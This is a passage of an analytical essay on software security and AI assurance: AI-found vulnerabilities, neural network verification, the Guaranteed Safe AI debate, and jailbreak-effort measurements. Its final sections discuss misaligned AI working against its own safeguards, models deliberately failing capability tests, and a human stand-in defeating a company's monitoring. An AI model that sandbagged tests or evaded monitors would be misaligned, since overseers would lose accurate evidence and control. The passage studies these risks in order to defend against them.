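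Fixes can also introduce flaws. If every fix adds *r* new flaws on average, clearing *F* flaws takes *F*/(1 − *r*) fixes. At *r* = 0.3 that means 43% more fixes, and at *r* = 1 the work never ends. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models from the first half of 2026 patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities. The models seldom blocked every way of exploiting a flaw without also changing how the program behaved. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine bugs, but they suggest that a defender cannot yet automate repair as freely as the search for flaws.

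More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's spring repair campaign. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that by November security fixes took up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. Firefox's head, Ajit Varma, was optimistic that engineers could fix bugs before criminals used them. Google's Chrome team fixed a record 429 bugs in June. Few other software makers have as many engineers to reassign.

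### Flaws that the owner already knows about

A company that finds more flaws than it can fix has to ship some of them. If it confirms 100 before a release and repairs 60, Sistany calls the 60% its remediation coverage and the other 40 the residue. However much the company spent on searching, an attacker who copies its list of open bugs gets 40 flaws already confirmed and ranked by severity. The cost of breaking the product is then at most the cost of stealing the list, perhaps by bribing one engineer.

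The flaws left unfixed also tend to be valuable to attackers. Teams fix the cheap ones first, and the expensive ones that remain are often mistakes in the basic design, which attackers value because so much else depends on it. Sistany admits exceptions, such as parser bugs, which are usually cheap to fix but still fetch high prices.

Sistany could find no public data on how many known flaws companies ship, so he uses figures on how quickly organisations install fixes. In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities that criminals or spies were already exploiting, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. They still closed the cases they reached in about nine days, but the number of cases had grown by 78%. Most of this happened before the models described here existed, so AI is not the main cause, but its discoveries are adding to a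 backlog that was already growing.

Buyers cannot see how many known flaws a manufacturer has left unfixed. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting it, but finding a flaw and postponing the fix does not trigger such a report. As a result, only the manufacturer could estimate how much effort by attackers a product can withstand.

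### Which systems favour the defender

A proposed signature scheme like HAWK is close to the ideal case for searching for attacks before deployment. Its specification is short and doesn't change during review, and its designers can run every available model on it before anyone relies on it. HAWK was not yet in use, so nobody had to install an update because of the attack. The search cost $100,000, which is a lot for one researcher but very little compared with the cost of replacing a deployed standard.

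Firefox is harder to judge. It is very large and changes constantly, but one organisation, Mozilla, controls it, can test new code before release, and sends updates directly to users. Because Firefox has a sandbox, one missed bug is rarely enough to compromise a user's computer. These are good reasons to expect that Mozilla's approach will keep increasing the effort an attack takes, though not that it will remove every flaw.

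Attackers have the advantage with devices such as a cheap router or a hospital's infusion pump. AI can search their software as easily as other software, but the manufacturer may have few engineers and the owner may not install a fix for years. Publishing a fix could even help attackers more than owners. Money for securing these devices is better spent before sale, on proving that the code exposed to the network is correct and on limiting the damage a break-in can do. An infusion pump with a small, separately verified component that caps the dose would still have flaws, but an attacker who exploited one could not deliver a lethal overdose without getting past the cap.

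## Whether AI systems themselves can be shown safe enough

A cap on an infusion pump's dose works because doctors roughly agree on what an overdose is, and an engineer can write the limit as a number. Nobody has a comparably precise definition of the harm that the large neural networks behind chatbots and AI agents must not cause.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on that person's circumstances and on how the world works, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network. Developers can also use a measurable substitute, such as reviewers' ratings, but a system trained to earn high ratings may give harmful answers that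 reviewers like.

A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of weights. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs score well on examples, so nobody writes the network's behaviour line by line. The seL4 developers could prove invariants because they had designed the kernel to have them. A trained network has no such design, and nobody can read its weights as a programmer reads the check *s* + *n* ≤ 10.

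### What verifiers can prove about a network

Researchers can still prove some things about networks. The usual property is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change the answer. Let *x* be a photo that the network *f* classifies correctly as *y*. The network is robust at *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value *i*.

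If ε is 2/255, an attacker may change each value by up to two of its 255 brightness steps, which people would hardly notice. A small colour photo with 3,072 such values has more than 10^2000 permitted variants, so testing them all is impossible.

A verifier works with ranges instead. For example, a toy network might have one input *x* between −1 and 1, two hidden units *h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), and the output *h*₁ + *h*₂. The claim to verify is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

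1. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the claim, because it ignores the fact that the two units are never both positive.
2. The verifier therefore splits the problem. If *x* ≥ 0, then *h*₂ = 0 and the output is at most 1.
3. If *x* ≤ 0, then *h*₁ = 0 and the output is again at most 1. That completes the proof.

Each unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so a thousand such units could mean 2^1000 cases. Good verifiers compute tighter ranges to avoid splitting most units into separate on and off cases, but nobody expects a method that is fast for every network. One set of test problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), consists of logical formulae rewritten as small networks. A verifier that was always fast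 would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

The best of the thirteen tools in that competition settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems by finding a proof or a counterexample. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, settled 3,108.

These networks are mostly small. The largest has 138 million weights, while leading language models probably have hundreds of billions or more. One set of problems uses transformers, the type of network behind language models, but its designers kept them below 80,000 weights because transformers are hard to verify. The permitted changes are also small. In one robotics problem, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

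The problems closest to chatbot safety involve two networks of about 4,000 weights each. One classifies sentences from a medical dataset, chosen because chatbots can give harmful medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. A proof wouldn't cover the language model or any rewording that falls outside the box.

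### Certified robustness

Certified robustness means that somebody has proved the bound around an input. Empirical robustness means only that the attacks people tried have failed. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers for which the difference is measurable. Their designers ran a leading verifier for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test photos per network:

| Photos and permitted change | Network | Correct on the original photo | Proved robust | Undecided |
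|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

For the network in the first row, the true share of robust photos lies between 66.0% and 72.6%, depending on the undecided cases. For the wide network it lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, so nobody knows which network is more robust. Better attacks can only lower the upper figure, and better proofs can only raise the lower one.

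A developer who reports only that attacks failed is giving an upper estimate of the system's security, and better attacks can lower it a long way. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked largely by obstructing the standard attack method, and with modified attacks they defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

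Training a network so that it can be certified lowers its accuracy. The network that has to tolerate changes of 8/255 misclassifies more than 40% of ordinary photos from only ten categories, while networks trained without this requirement get over 95% right. The verifiers are also part of the trusted base. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and the tool in fourth place gave 94 such answers. Many verifiers use exact arithmetic in their analysis, while the real network rounds. The same kind of mismatch allowed the flawed buffer check to have a valid proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

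Even a perfect verifier would prove something only about small changes to known photos. Extending the method to a chatbot would require a much larger verifier and a definition of harm.

### Proofs about actions

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building safe systems from simple, proven components. The lowest layer would be hardware that erases its secret keys if anybody tampers with it. Larger systems would combine such components, and each system's proof would rely on the proofs of its parts. Where possible, AI would extract what a neural network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that people can verify, which would then replace the network.

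Tegmark and Omohundro are also among the seventeen authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes a broader family of approaches with three parts:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of some kind of harm.
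- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system or its output meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose an AI system decides each day how much water to release from a reservoir. The reservoir holds 100 units, at most 20 flow in per day, and releasing more than 25 would flood a town. If the level is *L* and the AI proposes to release *r*, a gatekeeper accepts only if

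*r* ≤ 25 and *L* + 20 − *r* ≤ 100.

At a level of 90, the gatekeeper rejects a release of 5, because the level could reach 105. It accepts a release of 15. Releasing 20 never floods the town or lets the level rise, so it is a safe choice every day. A simple backup controller can release 20 whenever the gatekeeper rejects a proposal.

The network may have chosen 15 for reasons that nobody understands, but the proof doesn't depend on them. This is why the programme proves properties of the gatekeeper. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the task to chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays well. The developers can also replace the network with a better one without redoing the proof, so many systems can share the work that went into the world model and specification.

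The model can still be wrong, for instance if a storm brings 40 units in a day. If the probability of such an error is at most ε per step, the system stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With a daily ε of one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten years is only 69%. With one in a million it is 99.6%, but by the rule of three, supporting that ε by observation alone would take three million days without an error, or about 8,200 years. The calculation also assumes that the AI doesn't steer towards situations in which the model fails. An AI trying hard to reach a goal might do so, even without hostile intent, if the model's mistakes make a shortcut look safe.

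A world model learned from data does not have to be written by hand, but it is harder to trust. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that a system that predicts accurately can still make unsafe decisions because of errors in what it observes or remembers. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can also analyse formally, and cites early work in which researchers could measure the model's error.

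### Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and the replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* identifies the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantial. Dickson's main objection resembles Fetzer's, but he adds that the worst threats from AI involve human bodies and minds, which are especially hard to model. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of that risk.

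Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both criticise the proposal for a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting what an unfamiliar virus would do would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

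Defenders reply that a machine could provably refuse to make *certain* pathogens, which is a much narrower property. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose this, but they also propose verifying that any given sequence has a low risk of harmful use. The critics are right about this broader proposal. The narrower one is realistic, but it doesn't cover a pathogen that nobody has listed, which is what people fear a capable AI might design.

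Another reply is that the guarantees need not be absolute. Martinez Suñe objects to Dickson's claim that proponents expect failure rates of zero, because a specification can allow a stated probability of harm. A world model can also list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the proof then has to cover the whole list. This works for a patient who may press a pump's button at any time, but not for a chatbot if the list includes reading a harmless answer and then hurting somebody, because then no answer is provably safe.

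Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is unconvincing because a guarantee has to cover everyone in advance, while a swindler, for example, can correct mistakes along the way and needs a model of people that works on only some of them.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Whether this is worth the effort depends on the case. Once the reservoir's limits are written down, a machine can check thousands of proposals against them, but nobody has anything comparable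 for misinformation.

He also argues that networks have far too many weights to reason about, and that handwritten software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Both are good objections to verifying networks or replacing them with code, but a gatekeeper does neither. Its drawback is that it rejects useful actions that nobody can prove safe. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how much economically valuable work would remain if AI systems did only what people can formally verify, and how anyone would model human psychology soundly. If very little work would remain, companies will use AI without gatekeepers.

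Omohundro warns of hostile AI systems and concludes that there is no alternative to proofs. Other defenders of the programme add that training one company's model to behave well doesn't stop anyone from retraining an open-weight model for attacks. These arguments make a strong case for proving infrastructure secure against AI, but they don't make it any easier to prove that an AI system is itself safe.

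### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple designed. It set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a gatekeeper, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have most of the abilities he needed. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant.

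Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million moved from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme will therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, until it ends in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects will share £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. ARIA's chief executive is now Kathleen Fisher, who led the HACMS programme that rebuilt the helicopter.

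The programme has thus moved from proving AI safe towards using AI to prove other things safe. Even a sceptical commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought the work on software security worth saving, and this year's machine-written proofs suggest that work was promising. The harder questions remain open. One that Ammann lists, and Dickson also raised, is how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system actually in use.

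### Expert-hours

Companies that release AI models must now rely mainly on the effort standard. Their safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters that block what gets through. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a whole category of dangerous requests. Testers can count the hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak.

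The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though finding them was taking more effort. For requests about biological weapons, its experts needed about ten minutes to find one in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

Anthropic reported in early 2025 that outside testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype filter without finding a universal jailbreak. If the chance of success per hour was constant, this suggests with 95% confidence that finding one would take at least 1,000 hours on average. Participants in a public challenge then spent about 3,700 hours on a later version and found at least one universal jailbreak.

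That is less than two years' work for one person, and roughly what the ten-person criminal group in RAND's third level could do in a few months. Superhuman effort, at ten million hours, is about 2,700 times as much. The safeguards may well stop an impulsive amateur, but these figures don't show that they would stop an organised group.

Until the company blocks it, a published universal jailbreak takes the next user only minutes to apply, like the published script for the payment terminal. An attacker who finds one company's safeguards too strong can also try another company's model, or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Strengthening one model's safeguards therefore adds to the attacker's work only until switching to another suitable model is easier, although it does give the company's customers and regulators a reason to trust that model more.

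Still, the measure has an advantage over the proof-based programme because it needs no formal definition of harm. Testers can agree that a particular set of instructions for making a weapon is dangerous without agreeing on a general rule. But the result covers only the kinds of harm the testers thought to look for.

### Simple guards around untrusted AI

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked for decades on the safety of critical systems, argue for minimizing trust in AI. Engineers traditionally need a nearly complete understanding of any component on which safety depends, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning. They propose surrounding the AI with simpler components, some of them conventionally engineered and highly assured, that can prevent it from doing harm.

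How much a guard can do depends on what it has to judge:

| What the AI produces | What a simple guard can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A release of water | The level and flow stay within limits | Whether farmers get enough water |
| A bank payment | The amount is below a cap and two people have approved it | Whether the recipient is a fraudster |
| A computer program | It comes with a valid proof of memory safety | Whether it does what the user wanted |
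| Advice to a person | Very little | Whether the person comes to harm |

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards themselves need AI. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to recognise vehicles, and only machine learning does that well. They suggest limiting the damage with different kinds of sensors, several layers of defence, and components that each work only in narrow, well-understood conditions.

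Rushby's earlier bound with Littlewood, *c* + *p*_A × *p*_B, helps explain why this matters. If the car's controller and its guard use the same image-recognition network, both fail when it misclassifies a white lorry as bright sky. The chance of such a shared fault, *c*, then makes up most of the sum.

Developers can hope to make a cap on payments perfect, but a guard that judges language is usually another neural network, and such a network almost certainly gives a wrong answer to *some* input. The chance that the guard has any flaw, *p*_B, is therefore close to 1, and the bound is no better than the AI's own failure rate, *p*_A. An attacker who can choose the input pushes *p*_A towards 1 as well. Such a guard may still be worth having, but the case for it has to rest on the effort needed to fool it.

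### Strong safeguards or limited abilities

So far the attacker has been a person, but an AI system might also work against its own safeguards. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The effort standard still applies, with the AI as the attacker. *C* is now the effort needed to get past the safeguards and *B* is what the AI can do, so a developer can argue that *C* is high, that *B* is low, or both.

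Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats these arguments separately. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to act without people noticing. Others concern whether the models are misaligned, and whether safeguards would prevent harm if they were. Anthropic is much more confident about some of these than others. It considers hidden, severe misalignment that affects a model in all circumstances "very unlikely", but considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

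METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

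The distinction matters because one reason lasts longer than the other. A thick steel safe stays hard to open when the burglar improves a little, but a flimsy safe that is secure only because the burglar has no tools stops being secure when he buys some. AI companies add abilities with every more capable model, so an argument from limited abilities has to be made again for each new model before anyone relies on it.

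Showing that a model lacks an ability is also difficult. Failing a test is good evidence of this only if the model was trying and the testers knew how to elicit its best performance. A misaligned model might fail deliberately, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models only to do well on the published tests.

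Outsiders often can't check the evidence either. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of this evidence, whereas they could check a published proof themselves.

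The limits of the models' abilities may already be shifting. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Developers can prepare for stronger models by testing their safeguards against a person who is more capable than current models. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher standing in for an AI model defeated Anthropic's monitoring with modest effort, though METR judged that this would be very hard for current models. If the monitoring had held, Anthropic would have had some evidence that would still count after its models next improved. Instead, the test supported only the argument that current models are safe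 because their abilities are limited.
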